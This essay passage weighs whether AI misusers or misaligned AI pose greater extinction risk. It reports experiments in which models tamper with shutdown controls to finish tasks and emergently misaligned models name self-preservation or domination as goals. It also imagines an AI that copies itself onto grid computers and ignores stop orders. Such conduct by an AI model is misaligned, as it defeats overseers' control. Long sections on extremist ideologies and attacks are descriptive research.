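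I find the objections fairly strong, but even if Barak's argument succeeds, it is awkward for the self-interest argument because it is about means. If good AIs can contain a misaligned one because they outnumber it, they can presumably also contain a murderous human with an obedient AI, as Altman hoped. Both dangers would then shrink for a reason unrelated to the difference in motive that premise 6 relies on.

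### What misaligned models do in experiments

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether current models break rules to get something useful, such as more computing power or a delayed shutdown. The study gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks. In one, the model had to save a training run before a cost-control system ended it. It could export its work and request an extension, or tamper with the shutdown controls. Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for 1,680 runs.

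The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. About two-thirds of these runs came from two of Google's Gemini models. When the researchers blocked the honest route, so that the models could finish the task only by taking a forbidden shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This looks more like an employee cutting corners than an AI with plans of its own, since in every case the models took the shortcut to complete a task that somebody had assigned.

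Other researchers make models misbehave on purpose. If they train a model further on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without saying so, it often starts giving nasty answers on unrelated subjects. This is called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) lists such models' responses about what they would pursue if nobody controlled them. Responses from models trained on bad trivia answers included world domination, chaos, personal gain and self-preservation. Taken literally, some of these goals, such as world domination, require living people.

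But it would be a mistake to take them literally. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and had another AI sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They calculated an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all 20 answers agree and 20 if they all conflict. Leading commercial models averaged 1.06. The narrowly trained models had between about 1.1 and 2.3 times as many positions as such a baseline. Asked who it was, a model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. A model that other researchers had described as adopting Adolf Hitler's persona was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was.

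So these models may not have a stable goal to report. The two least consistent also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, which suggests that the extra training had damaged them more generally. Graham and colleagues conclude that we may learn little from such models about an AI that is both misaligned and consistent.

The muddle is no reassurance about much stronger systems, which might hold one bad goal steadily. The low rate of rule-breaking isn't much reassurance either, because no model in these tests had a real chance to take over anything. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game. The comparison is fair, but it also means that no direct test supports MIRI's own forecast.

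### When a harmful order meets an AI with its own goals

Misuse and misalignment can happen together. An AI might carry out a harmful order and then go on to do something that nobody ordered.

Suppose the ransom gang tells its AI to lock the records of twenty hospitals, and the AI has picked up a tendency to protect its access to computers. It locks the records and copies itself onto the machines that run the power grid so that nobody can remove it. When the hospitals pay and the gang orders it to stop, it ignores the order. The gang wanted the power to stay on, but its wishes limited the damage only while the AI obeyed.

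Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found something similar on a small scale in their blocked-path result, where models were more likely to take things without permission when an assigned job required it. MIRI argues that in the extreme case, whoever builds a superintelligence doesn't have it, "rather, the ASI has you". If so, a dictator who ordered a superintelligence to win a war would be no safer than anyone else.

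This is another way for premise 4 to fail, even if the person planned carefully. It also makes a strict division between the two dangers misleading. A criminal who removes an AI's safeguards to misuse it may also remove whatever kept its other tendencies in check. But an AI with its own goals might refuse the order or report the gang.

### How directly survival matters to each

A person needs the world to survive, so someone who set out to end it would have to act against that need, out of despair or conviction. An AI might also depend on people, for repairs and electricity, and while it did, it would have a reason to keep at least some of them alive. It would lose that reason once machines could do the work. Human survival would then depend on whether the AI happened to care about it, or whether letting people live used too few resources for the AI to bother stopping it.

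An ordinary thief or president has an interest in a living world that a misaligned AI need not share, so it is easier to imagine an AI causing extinction, whether deliberately or carelessly. This doesn't show that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, since it might give up Christiano's trillionth of its resources to spare them. The contrast also doesn't apply to people who have already overridden their interest in a living world, and who may be worse than an indifferent machine.

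## Antinatalist, misanthropic and radical ecological ideologies

Premise 1, that misusers' aims need other people alive, is false for anyone who wants an Earth without people. Followers of several small schools of thought believe such an Earth would be better than ours. How much they weaken the self-interest argument depends on what they do. Someone can believe that extinction would be good without urging others to kill for it, attempting it, or being capable of causing it. Most people who hold these views neither advocate nor attempt killing, and some of those who turned to violence wanted survivors.

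### Benatar's argument against being born

*Antinatalism* is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. If everyone acted on it from today, humanity would die out in a little over a century. Its best-known defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar, who compares a situation in which some person, X, exists with one in which X never does. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to critics, starts from four claims:

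1. Pain is bad when it exists.
2. Pleasure is good when it exists.
3. When there is no pain, that is good, even if nobody is there to enjoy it.
4. When there is no pleasure, that is not bad, unless somebody is there to miss it.

If X never exists, X's pains never happen, which is better than if they did. X's pleasures never happen either, but by the fourth claim that is no loss, because there is no X to miss them. So never existing has an advantage over existing, with no disadvantage to offset it. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, however much pleasure the life contains, even if its only pain is one toothache in eighty years.

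The third and fourth claims look lopsided, but Benatar defends them with judgements most people already make. We think it wrong to have a child who would be miserable, but we don't think anyone has a duty to have a child who would be happy. We are sad for people suffering in distant countries, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a simpler principle explains the judgement about children: people may start a life if, and only if, it would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this restates the judgement without explaining it, and doesn't account for the island. Metz also objects that the amounts of pleasure and pain ought to matter. Many readers will probably disagree with Benatar here, since it is hard to believe that the toothache settles the question.

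Benatar's antinatalism is not an argument for killing anyone. He sets a higher bar for a life worth starting than for a life worth continuing, because someone who already exists has an interest in going on living and death seriously harms them. In *On Being Misinterpreted*, a 2025 essay for The Philosophical Salon, he adds that killing people violates their right to decide for themselves when life has become worse than death. He also opposes legal limits on having children, and would welcome human extinction only if people chose it.

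McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett argue in *Better No Longer to Be* that if Benatar is right about the asymmetry and about how bad our lives are, he must also accept *promortalism*, the view that it is better for those already alive to die. The worry is understandable, because a dead person, like a person who never existed, isn't around to miss future pleasures. Whether promortalism follows then depends largely on whether death is bad enough in itself to outweigh the suffering it prevents, as Benatar thinks it usually is.

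Even if McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett are right, the belief that death would be better for someone does not by itself imply that killing them is permissible. Writers on extremism disagree about whether promortalists accept killing. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) describes them as opposed to harming others, while *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) says they favour early death whether or not the person agrees to it. The label "promortalist" alone is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is dangerous.

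### Smart's world-exploder

Negative utilitarians hold that only reducing suffering matters, so they can justify killing more easily than people who also believe in rights. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at some point, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a ruler who accepted negative utilitarianism would have a duty to use it. Smart called this ruler "the benevolent world-exploder" and meant the example as an objection, since a theory that requires murdering everyone is presumably wrong.

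The philosopher Simon Knutsson has replied that other theories face similar problems. A traditional utilitarian wants the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering, and so would have a duty to kill everyone if that were the way to replace them with much happier beings. Knutsson concludes that the world-exploder is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to the negative kind. This seems right as a comparison of theories, but the practical difference is large, because Knutsson's killer needs a supply of happier beings in addition to the weapon that would be enough for Smart's ruler.

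Smart's example also assumes a weapon that is painless and certain to work, and no real attacker has anything like it. An attack that killed nearly everyone would still leave millions of bereaved and hungry survivors, whose descendants might eventually repopulate the planet. A careful negative utilitarian would expect a failed attempt to cause enormous suffering, and so has a strong reason not to try. But this reason depends on failure being likely, and better technology could make it less likely.

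### Efilism

*Efilism*, from "life" spelled backwards, is the view that all sentient life, including animals, should end. Gary Mosher, a New Jersey man, invented it and has promoted it in hundreds of YouTube videos. An efilist group on Reddit called DNA and the suffering of conscious beings "the greatest problem in the universe" in its description (The Intercept, 2025).

Mosher has made conflicting statements about violence. The Long Beach Post quotes a video in which he warned that "the end game will require some unpleasant activity". In the same video he said he wasn't advocating killing everybody as a first option, "Frankly, because I can't do it." He told the newspaper that he does not encourage or incite violence. If he meant the remark about killing everybody literally, his stated reason for restraint was that he lacked the means, and he did not mention needing anyone to stay alive.

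Efilists have one reason to keep people alive. If humanity vanished tomorrow, wild animals would go on starving and being eaten for hundreds of millions of years, with nobody left to stop it. A consistent efilist therefore needs people, or machines capable of the job, to last until the final animal has died. A plague that killed only humans would defeat this purpose. But an angry efilist may not reason this far, and Benatar thinks it is hubris to suppose that people could manage such a project well.

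### Fewer people, or none, for the sake of nature

Other extinctionists are motivated by the harm humans do to the rest of nature. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded by the American activist Les Knight, asks people to stop having children so that the biosphere can recover. It wants everyone to make this choice freely, so it threatens no living person.

The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola used far more violent language. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), a study of whether terrorists could destroy humanity, quotes him saying that he would sacrifice himself to press a button if millions of people would die. But killing ten million people would remove only about one person in 800 worldwide. Linkola wanted a much smaller population under strict ecological rule, so his goal required some people to survive.

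The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto calls humanity an "alien species" and a "cancer", and urges its removal from the planet. Kallenborn and Ackerman also cite a 1989 article in *Earth First! Journal*, a radical environmentalist magazine, that solicited research on a disease that would kill only humans. The article gave our species an obscene mock-Latin name, which suggests that it was at least partly a joke. It is often hard to tell whether such writing is serious, and a reader might take a joke seriously. No known attack has been linked to either text.

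Ted Kaczynski wanted industrial civilisation to collapse but humanity to survive. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. His 1995 manifesto accepted that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world could no longer feed its population without advanced technology. His goal did not require most people now living to survive.

A group called RISE came closer to wanting extinction. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes it as a Chicago group that meant to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally minded revolutionaries. Two students, Allen Schwandner and Steven Pera, led the plot, which involved spreading disease. By the time police arrested them in January 1972, they had narrowed their target from nearly everyone on Earth to the Chicago area. Some of their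 recruits had informed on them, and nobody died.

Premise 1 is technically true of RISE, because its plan needed some people alive, though very few. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that repopulating the Earth requires a habitable planet, so the plotters had a reason to avoid anything that would ruin it. But the survival of the species would still have depended on whether a handful of students could protect themselves from their own weapon. For RISE, then, the self-interest argument depends almost entirely on premise 4, that the harm done stays close to the harm intended.

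### People who would welcome replacement by AI

Some people would accept a future without humans so long as AI took our place. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. More recently, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), has argued in talks that we should prepare for AI to succeed us and not resist it. People often call this view *AI successionism*. Its supporters tend to think more capable minds would make better use of the universe than we would, or that handing over to them is a natural next step in evolution.

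Unlike efilists, who want an empty universe, successionists want a full one. Successionism doesn't require anyone's death. People could live out their lives and have fewer children, or merge with machines, while AI gradually took over. Successionists also have a practical reason to oppose any disaster that kills everyone soon, because AI still depends on people for electricity and repairs. Premise 1 therefore holds for them until machines can do that work. A misaligned AI would need people until then for the same reason.

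Successionists' views matter more for loss of control than for misuse. Someone who sees AI as a worthy heir to humanity may not fight to keep control of it, and might skimp on safeguards or even let an AI escape without wishing anyone harm. Some successionists work in AI research, so they have more influence over how the technology develops than any efilist is known to have had.

### The Palm Springs bombing

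On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him and injured four other people, all of whom later left hospital (The Washington Times, 2025). It gutted the clinic, which was closed at the time, but no embryos were lost. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, report that officials thought it might be the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California.

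Bartkus left a website and a half-hour recording. He said he was angry that he existed and that nobody had obtained his consent. He called himself a promortalist and described fertility treatment as the epitome of "pro-life ideology". On his website, he described the victory of efilism as the "end goal", after which people could begin "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he also cited negative utilitarianism. Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote in 2023 that no violent group or individual had explicitly adopted a strong form of that theory as its platform. Bartkus is only a partial counterexample, since he listed the theory alongside several others.

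According to OPB's *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* (2025), an FBI official spoke of Bartkus's "nihilistic ideations". Benatar and Baumgartner both explain that "nihilistic" is the wrong word for efilism. Efilists think suffering matters so much that life should end, so they reject the nihilist view that nothing matters.

But the doctrine may not fully explain the attack. Brian Levin, who studies extremism, thought the recording showed a hopeless young man who had distorted an obscure ideology to justify his suicidal despair. The woman Bartkus called his best friend had recently died, and she appears to have been an efilist too. Prosecutors charged her boyfriend with murder and said she might have persuaded him to kill her. If Levin is right, the ideology better explains Bartkus's choice of a fertility clinic than his wish to die.

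Pozzoli shows how much Bartkus cared about publicity. Bartkus said the attack was meant "to get people's attention", tried to livestream it, and wrote answers to the questions he expected outsiders to ask. Premise 1 is false of his ultimate goal, but it is true of this attack because he needed living people to hear about it and adopt his view. An efilist who could end all life directly would not need an audience.

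Bartkus also used AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites chat records from January 2025 in which he researched how to make powerful explosions, and it names only him as the user. The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) reports that, according to prosecutors, both he and his alleged supplier consulted a chatbot. If the allegation is true, this was clearly misuse, but it is much less clear how much it helped him. The supplier had allegedly been buying materials for more than two years by then, and the two men ran experiments together in a garage, so they might have built the bomb without AI.

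The alleged supplier was Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state who had met Bartkus in antinatalist forums online. A month before the bombing, someone on social media asked Park whether he would press a button to wipe out a tribe and hasten the extinction of life on Earth, and he answered "Yes". Four days after the bombing he flew to Europe. Polish authorities detained him, and American officers arrested him in New York on 3 June. He died in a Los Angeles jail on 24 June, according to the Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide*. Free Malaysia Today's *Suspect in California fertility clinic bombing took own life at jail* (2025) confirms that the medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. Park was awaiting trial, so no court tested the case against him.

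### How few went from belief to attempt

| Case | Belief: would a world without people be better? | Advocacy of killing | Attempt | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benatar | Yes | No, he opposes it | None | None |
| Voluntary Human Extinction Movement | Yes | No | None | None |
| Mosher | Yes, and without animals too | Ambiguous; he denies inciting violence | None | None, by his own account |
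| AI successionists | Often, if AI takes our place | Not as part of the doctrine | None known | Some influence over AI development |
| Linkola | No, he wanted far fewer people | Yes | None | None |
| Gaia Liberation Front | Yes | Yes, of everyone | None known | None known |
| Kaczynski | No, he wanted an end to industry | Yes | Bombs that killed three people | Far too little to bring down civilisation |
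| RISE | Almost; a chosen few would remain | Yes, among its recruits | A plot that police stopped | Far too little for its original aim |
| Bartkus and, allegedly, Park | Yes, and without animals too | Park said he would press the button | A bomb that killed only Bartkus | Enough to wreck a building |

People attempted violence only in the last three cases, and none of them tried to kill all humans. Kaczynski and RISE wanted some people to survive. Bartkus ultimately wanted no humans left, but the clinic he attacked was closed.

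How rarely believers turn to violence is hard to estimate, because believers are hard to count. Some people join antinatalist forums out of curiosity or to argue, and many believers never join. Pozzoli notes that efilism appeared in the late 2000s and had no earlier link to ideologically motivated violent extremism. The next decade could be different, since Baxter (2025) reports in *Was 'efilism' the extreme ideology behind the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing?* that antinatalism has been gaining ground online and becoming more radical. The efilism group on Reddit banned violent speech, though Pozzoli suspects its moderators did so partly to avoid trouble with Reddit.

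Believers may hold back because they reject killing or because they couldn't kill everyone. Benatar and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement clearly reject killing, and most antinatalists presumably do too. Cheaper technology alone would be far from enough to make them dangerous. But for people like Park, we have only an answer to a hypothetical question. Saying "Yes" online is easy, and many who say it would surely hesitate at a real button. Nobody has ever had one, so we can't know from the record how many would hesitate.

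Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. They still rate the chance of terrorists causing an existential disaster as extremely low in the near to medium term, partly because it would be much harder for a lone attacker than for a group, and few ideologies could unite a group behind such a goal. Recruiting has been hard. RISE's recruits informed on the group, and when Park posted in March 2025 looking for nearby antinatalists who might join a protest, nobody replied in public. An obedient AI that could do a group's technical work would reduce the need for recruits, and it would not have to share the attacker's beliefs.

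## Apocalyptic religious movements

The efilists and misanthropes wanted a world without people for its own sake. Members of some religious movements also hope to see the world destroyed, but only as a step towards something better, such as a purified Earth or a life beyond this one. Their aims may require that a few people survive, or only that souls do. Unlike Bartkus and Park, some of these movements have had money and thousands of followers.

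### What an afterlife does to the fear of dying

Hope, like despair, can make someone stop caring whether they survive an attack. If an attacker believes the soul goes on to a better place, a disaster that kills them along with everyone else doesn't defeat their purpose. Torres thinks this makes some religious terrorists more dangerous than political ones, who want to change the world and so need it to continue.

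Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term *cathartic utopianism* for the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Some who hold it expect a chosen few to survive the destruction and rebuild. Premise 1 is true of them, but it protects hardly anyone, as with RISE's plan for survivors. Others accept that everybody will die and trust that immortal souls will remain, so premise 1 is false of them.

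Belief in an afterlife can also change how killers think about their victims. The Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo taught that ordinary life gave people bad karma, which would condemn them to aeons in hell. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE*, its leaders had a member killed in 1989 because he planned to reveal a death they had covered up. They said the murder was a kindness because it stopped him from committing a terrible sin and earned him a better rebirth. Aum came to apply this reasoning to outsiders in general, and a movement that believes killing people helps them has no obvious reason to limit how many it kills.

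Psychologists have some evidence that people who believe in a soul find the end of the world easier to accept. *Belief in the immortal soul* (Levesque, 2016) describes five experiments by Uri Lifshin and colleagues in which people read an article predicting the end. Those who believed strongly in an immortal soul resisted the prediction less. These believers resisted it more if the researchers had first prompted them to think about living on through their work or in other people's memories. So even someone who expects to survive death may mind losing a world that would remember them. But agreeing that the end is coming is different from wanting it. Three of the experiments also had only about 80 participants each.

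### Waiting for the end, or bringing it about

People with a *passive* apocalyptic belief prepare for the end and leave the destruction to God or some other outside force, while those with an *active* one think believers must cause the destruction themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider only the active kind dangerous. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members of Aum, told the writer Lawrence Shainberg that groups on every continent embrace the idea of the world's end, but Aum was different because it tried to bring that end about.

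Theology may explain part of the difference. In Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, the historian Matthew Gabriele suggests that Christians who believe in predestination see little point in acting, because nothing they do could change God's timetable. Catholic and Orthodox traditions give people more influence, but believers have sometimes used it to delay the end rather than hasten it, for example by supporting a holy king or a movement for moral reform. Gabriele offers this only as a first thought and says he has no great answer.

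Passive believers might also welcome a disaster that somebody else starts. Gabriele says some Christian nationalists see the 2026 war with Iran as a step towards Armageddon, the final battle in the Book of Revelation. However, expecting a war to fulfil a prophecy doesn't give people the means to start one.

### Who was meant to survive

Aum's leader, Asahara Shoko, was a partially sighted yoga teacher who began by promising to save everyone. He taught that the world could avoid catastrophe if enough people became enlightened, but too few joined. By the end of 1989 his followers had killed the would-be whistleblower and a lawyer who was investigating the movement, along with the lawyer's wife and baby. Asahara and other members stood for parliament in February 1990 and lost badly. That spring he announced that an apocalypse was now inevitable and that only his followers would survive it. Lifton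 says Aum's leaders came to hope that a huge attack on Tokyo would start a third world war. On 20 March 1995 members released nerve gas on the city's subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The attack was probably meant to disrupt an expected police raid, not to start the war.

Aum wanted its own members to live. Some of them described to Lifton a vision of burning cities in which a small group of Aum practitioners meditated quietly in a corner. Lifton also says that as Asahara became more unstable, he pressed the view that everyone in the world must be killed to purify it, though not all his followers held so stark a view. If "everyone" meant everyone outside Aum, the survivors would have been roughly 10,000 members in Japan and some more in Russia.

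Heaven's Gate, an American group, believed that the Earth was about to be "recycled" and that a spacecraft was following the Hale-Bopp comet. In March 1997, 39 members willingly killed themselves, expecting to leave their bodies behind and board the spacecraft. They thought the recycling would happen without their help, so they had no reason to attack anybody else.

The Islamic State, as Torres described it in 2016, expected to fight the armies of the West at Dabiq, a small town in northern Syria. Part of the victorious Muslim army would then take Constantinople, the Antichrist would appear, Jesus would return, and God would judge those who rejected Islam. This prophecy requires many people to be alive, including a large enemy army. A weapon that killed everyone before the battle would prevent its fulfillment, so a sincere believer has a reason to avoid causing human extinction, but not to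 avoid a very large war.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also list the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, a far-right Christian group in the United States, as an example of cathartic utopianism. They don't say whether the group expected a few people to survive or only souls. Torres says the American Christian Identity movement believes it must purify the world through catastrophic violence before Jesus returns, which suggests that it expects some people to be alive when he does.

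Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill both everyone else and itself. Aum wanted outsiders dead and its members alive, while Heaven's Gate killed only its own members. This is good evidence that such groups are rare, but weaker evidence that apocalyptic groups would avoid causing human extinction, because a group can be wrong about who will survive. If its members trust karma or God to protect them, they have little reason to check whether their weapon would kill them too. Torres also thinks a movement that wants to kill everyone, including itself, could still appear, since the beliefs it would need already exist separately.

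### How many people expect the end

Matthew Billet and colleagues studied beliefs about the end of the world among ordinary people in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026). They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then a main survey of 1,409 Americans. Felton (2026) reports their main result in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, that 28.9 per cent agreed the world would end in their lifetime.

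Not all of the 28.9 per cent necessarily expect human extinction. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean extinction by "the end of the world", while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults, about four in ten said these were the end times, but only one in ten thought Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime.

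The researchers measured five aspects of belief. They then asked each person about one kind of global threat, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The actions were spending 10 per cent of national income on the threat, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

| Belief about the end of the world | Support for extreme action against global threats |
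| --- | --- |
| It is near | Higher |
| Humans will cause it | Higher |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Lower |
| I have some control over it | Higher |
| It will be a good thing | Higher, along with more tolerance of the risk |

The last row is odd, because people who look forward to the end of the world might be expected not to resist it. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the result also puzzled the researchers. Part of the explanation may be that overthrowing the social order counted as an extreme action, which might appeal to someone who hopes for a new world, whatever the threat.

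The universities' announcements of the study, UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* and UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, do not give the number of people who would welcome the end. Petrova reports that evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to view it more positively than others did, as a necessary step towards a better state, and that nonreligious people did not view it positively. Most people who welcome the end for this reason presumably expect somebody to enjoy that better state.

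The survey's questions were about preventing disasters, so we can't use it to estimate how many believers would cause one. But if about 28.9 per cent of American adults expect the world to end in their lifetime, that is more than 70 million people, and almost none of them have tried to bring it about. Expecting the end is therefore a very poor sign that someone is dangerous. The result for divine causation also suggests that many believers would do less than others to stop a catastrophe, even though they would never start one.

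### Does needing a future make movements moderate?

A movement that wants to last has to attract recruits, raise money and keep its members out of prison. Mass murder makes all of these harder, so leaders have practical reasons to avoid it even if their doctrine permits it. American counterterrorism officials relied on a similar argument until Aum's subway attack ended their confidence in it. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) quotes two former White House officials who recalled the accepted view that terrorists might want weapons of mass destruction to bargain with but would not use them.

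After Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, many officials overestimated the threat of chemical and biological terrorism. Four months after the attack, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator told a conference that such attacks were likely to happen repeatedly. A few scholars disagreed, including David Rapoport, who thought conventional weapons should remain the main concern. Specialists have since debated whether the focus on Aum left the United States less prepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the attackers used hijacked planes.

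Aum's history fits the argument badly. It needed recruits, but its harsh demands put most people off, and Reader considers its failure to attract them a significant cause of its violence. Asahara could have softened his teaching to gain followers, but he decided instead that most of humanity was beyond saving. Aum's wish to survive as an organisation didn't restrain it much either, since its leaders killed people to avoid scandal and probably attacked the subway to hold off the police.

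Few ideologies could unite a whole group behind mass killing, but Aum's leaders needed only a small inner circle to agree to it. The World Religions and Spirituality Project says many members, including some in the upper ranks, seem not to have known the extent of the weapons work. They could give the movement money and labour while believing they were working towards enlightenment.

The argument fits the Islamic State somewhat better, because a group that wants to govern needs subjects and fighters. It doesn't apply to Heaven's Gate, whose members thought their future lay beyond Earth. It also doesn't fit the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a Ugandan group, very well. Torres reports that the group killed 778 people after a prophecy failed and its members became restless. Losing its followers' trust made it more violent, although it didn't attack the wider world.

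Aum's history after 1995 supports the argument better. Between 80 and 90 per cent of its members left. About 1,000 people remained attached to its successor groups, which renounced violence and the doctrine that killing could save the victim. Japanese journalists spent years looking for "the next Aum", but none of the many groups they gave that label had shown any violent tendencies. Most apocalyptic movements probably have too much to lose. The danger is greater when a movement is failing and its leader blames the rest of the world, because it then has much less future to protect.

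## Nihilistic and suicidal attackers

Aum's leaders killed to bring about a purified world that their followers would live to see. Some attackers have no better world in mind. They hate people in general, or want to die and take others with them, so they might lose nothing they value if everybody died.

Premise 1, that misusers need other people alive to achieve their aims, looks weakest for these attackers. Most of us don't want the world to end because we want to go on living and we want things that only other people can give us. A suicidal killer no longer wants to live, but may still want something from other people, even if only attention.

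### A label for people who hate society

In March 2025 the US government began to describe some defendants in court papers as *nihilistic violent extremists*. *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* (Clifford, 2026) quotes the FBI's definition, which covers people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hating society as a whole and wanting "to bring about its collapse". Taken literally, that goal could be achieved without anything close to human extinction.

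The FBI applies the label to several overlapping online networks. The best known is 764, which a 15-year-old Texan founded and named after the first digits of his ZIP code, according to HSToday's *Frontline Watch*. Its members befriend children online, then blackmail them into making sexual images or hurting themselves. The label also covers No Lives Matter and Maniacs Murder Cult, which promote violence against strangers, and the True Crime Community, whose members are fascinated by mass killers.

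In November 2026 the FBI's deputy director told Congress that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases under the label, after a rise of about 85 per cent during the year. IANS's *US* (2026), which reports the testimony, notes that these are investigations, not attacks or convictions. The Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year* reports a near-500 per cent rise in arrests. The Daily Wire puts the rise at 490 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, counting state, federal and foreign arrests that resulted from FBI investigations. Some of this growth may reflect a new label and more investigators looking for people who fit it, so it is poor evidence that hatred of humanity has grown at a similar rate.

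Clifford, an analyst of extremist threats, wants the government to drop the label because a nihilist thinks nothing has any purpose, while the definition requires the offender to have goals. Klippenstein makes much the same complaint in *Pre-Teen Terrorists*. The more serious objection is that the label groups very different offenders together because they use the same chatrooms. Despite its name, No Lives Matter is a neo-Nazi *accelerationist* group, meaning it wants to hasten society's collapse so that white supremacists can take over. In 2024 it publicly disowned 764 for caring too much about Satanism and paedophilia and too little about this cause.

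The label can also hide what an attacker believed. After a shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, news reports linked the attackers to nihilistic violent extremism. Clifford found that the 75-page manifesto attributed to them mentions nihilism once, as something to fight, while both writers call themselves neo-Nazi accelerationists. Federal authorities accused one of the first defendants to receive the label, a 17-year-old from Wisconsin, of murdering his parents to finance a plot to assassinate President Trump. He said he wanted to "save the white race", so he presumably wanted some people to survive.

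Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* defends the term because it gives police forces a shared name for violence that older categories fit badly, but warns that officials could use it to play down white supremacism. The researcher Marc-André Argentino thinks the idea is useful but often misapplied. In *Beyond the Headlines*, he says that using the label as another name for 764 is a misuse.

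Clifford's distinctions matter for premise 1. Neo-Nazis' goals require white people to survive. Blackmailers need victims, and most studies of 764 find that its members want sexual gratification or status within the network. Excluding both groups from the 1,474 cases leaves an unknown, perhaps small, number in which someone wants only destruction.

The teenager who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in July 2024 may belong in that remainder. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, described a new kind of attacker, "fixated on that extreme violence, seemingly for its own sake". But in the same speech he called such young men "desperate for notoriety", which they can only get from other people.

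### Killers who do not expect to live

Murder-suicide shows that the wish to live doesn't restrain every killer. In the most common form, a man kills his wife or girlfriend and then himself. He has given up on his own future, but he wants to kill a particular person and has no grievance against unrelated people.

Mass shooters often die too. The FBI studied 160 attacks by gunmen in populated places in the United States between 2000 and 2013, and found that the attacker died by suicide in 64 (40 per cent). Others provoke the police into killing them, or expect to die but survive. The Violence Project, a research group that keeps a database of American mass shootings, studied 172 people who carried out public mass shootings between 1966 and 2019, and judged that 30 per cent were suicidal before the attack and another 39 per cent during it. Among attackers who were school pupils, the total was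 92 per cent.

These figures show that fear of death is a weak restraint on mass shooters. The share who set out to die may be lower than two-thirds, since some may have decided on it only when they saw no way to escape. Nearly all suicidal people are no danger to anybody else.

The terrorism scholar Simon Purdue, quoted in Just Security, calls the instinct for self-preservation "the last bulwark" that keeps many extremists from mass violence, and argues that nihilism weakens it. This seems plausible in general, but Purdue was writing about the 2022 shooting at a Fourth of July parade in Highland Park, Illinois. That attacker fled in disguise before the police caught him, which shows that someone can want to kill strangers at random and still want to get away.

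The two teenagers who killed 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999, and then themselves, are a harder case for premise 1. One of them had written in his journal that mankind should be killed and that nobody should survive. Taken literally, this is an omnicidal aim with no religious or ecological cause. Yet the pair attacked their own school, and on the videos they left behind they discussed which Hollywood director should film their story. A film needs an audience, so the one who kept the journal couldn't have had both fame and human extinction. His actions fit a wish for fame much better, but he had no means of killing everyone, so we can't know which he would have chosen.

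### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the crash was deliberate. They also found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for Lubitz two weeks earlier, and that Lubitz had hidden his illness from the airline.

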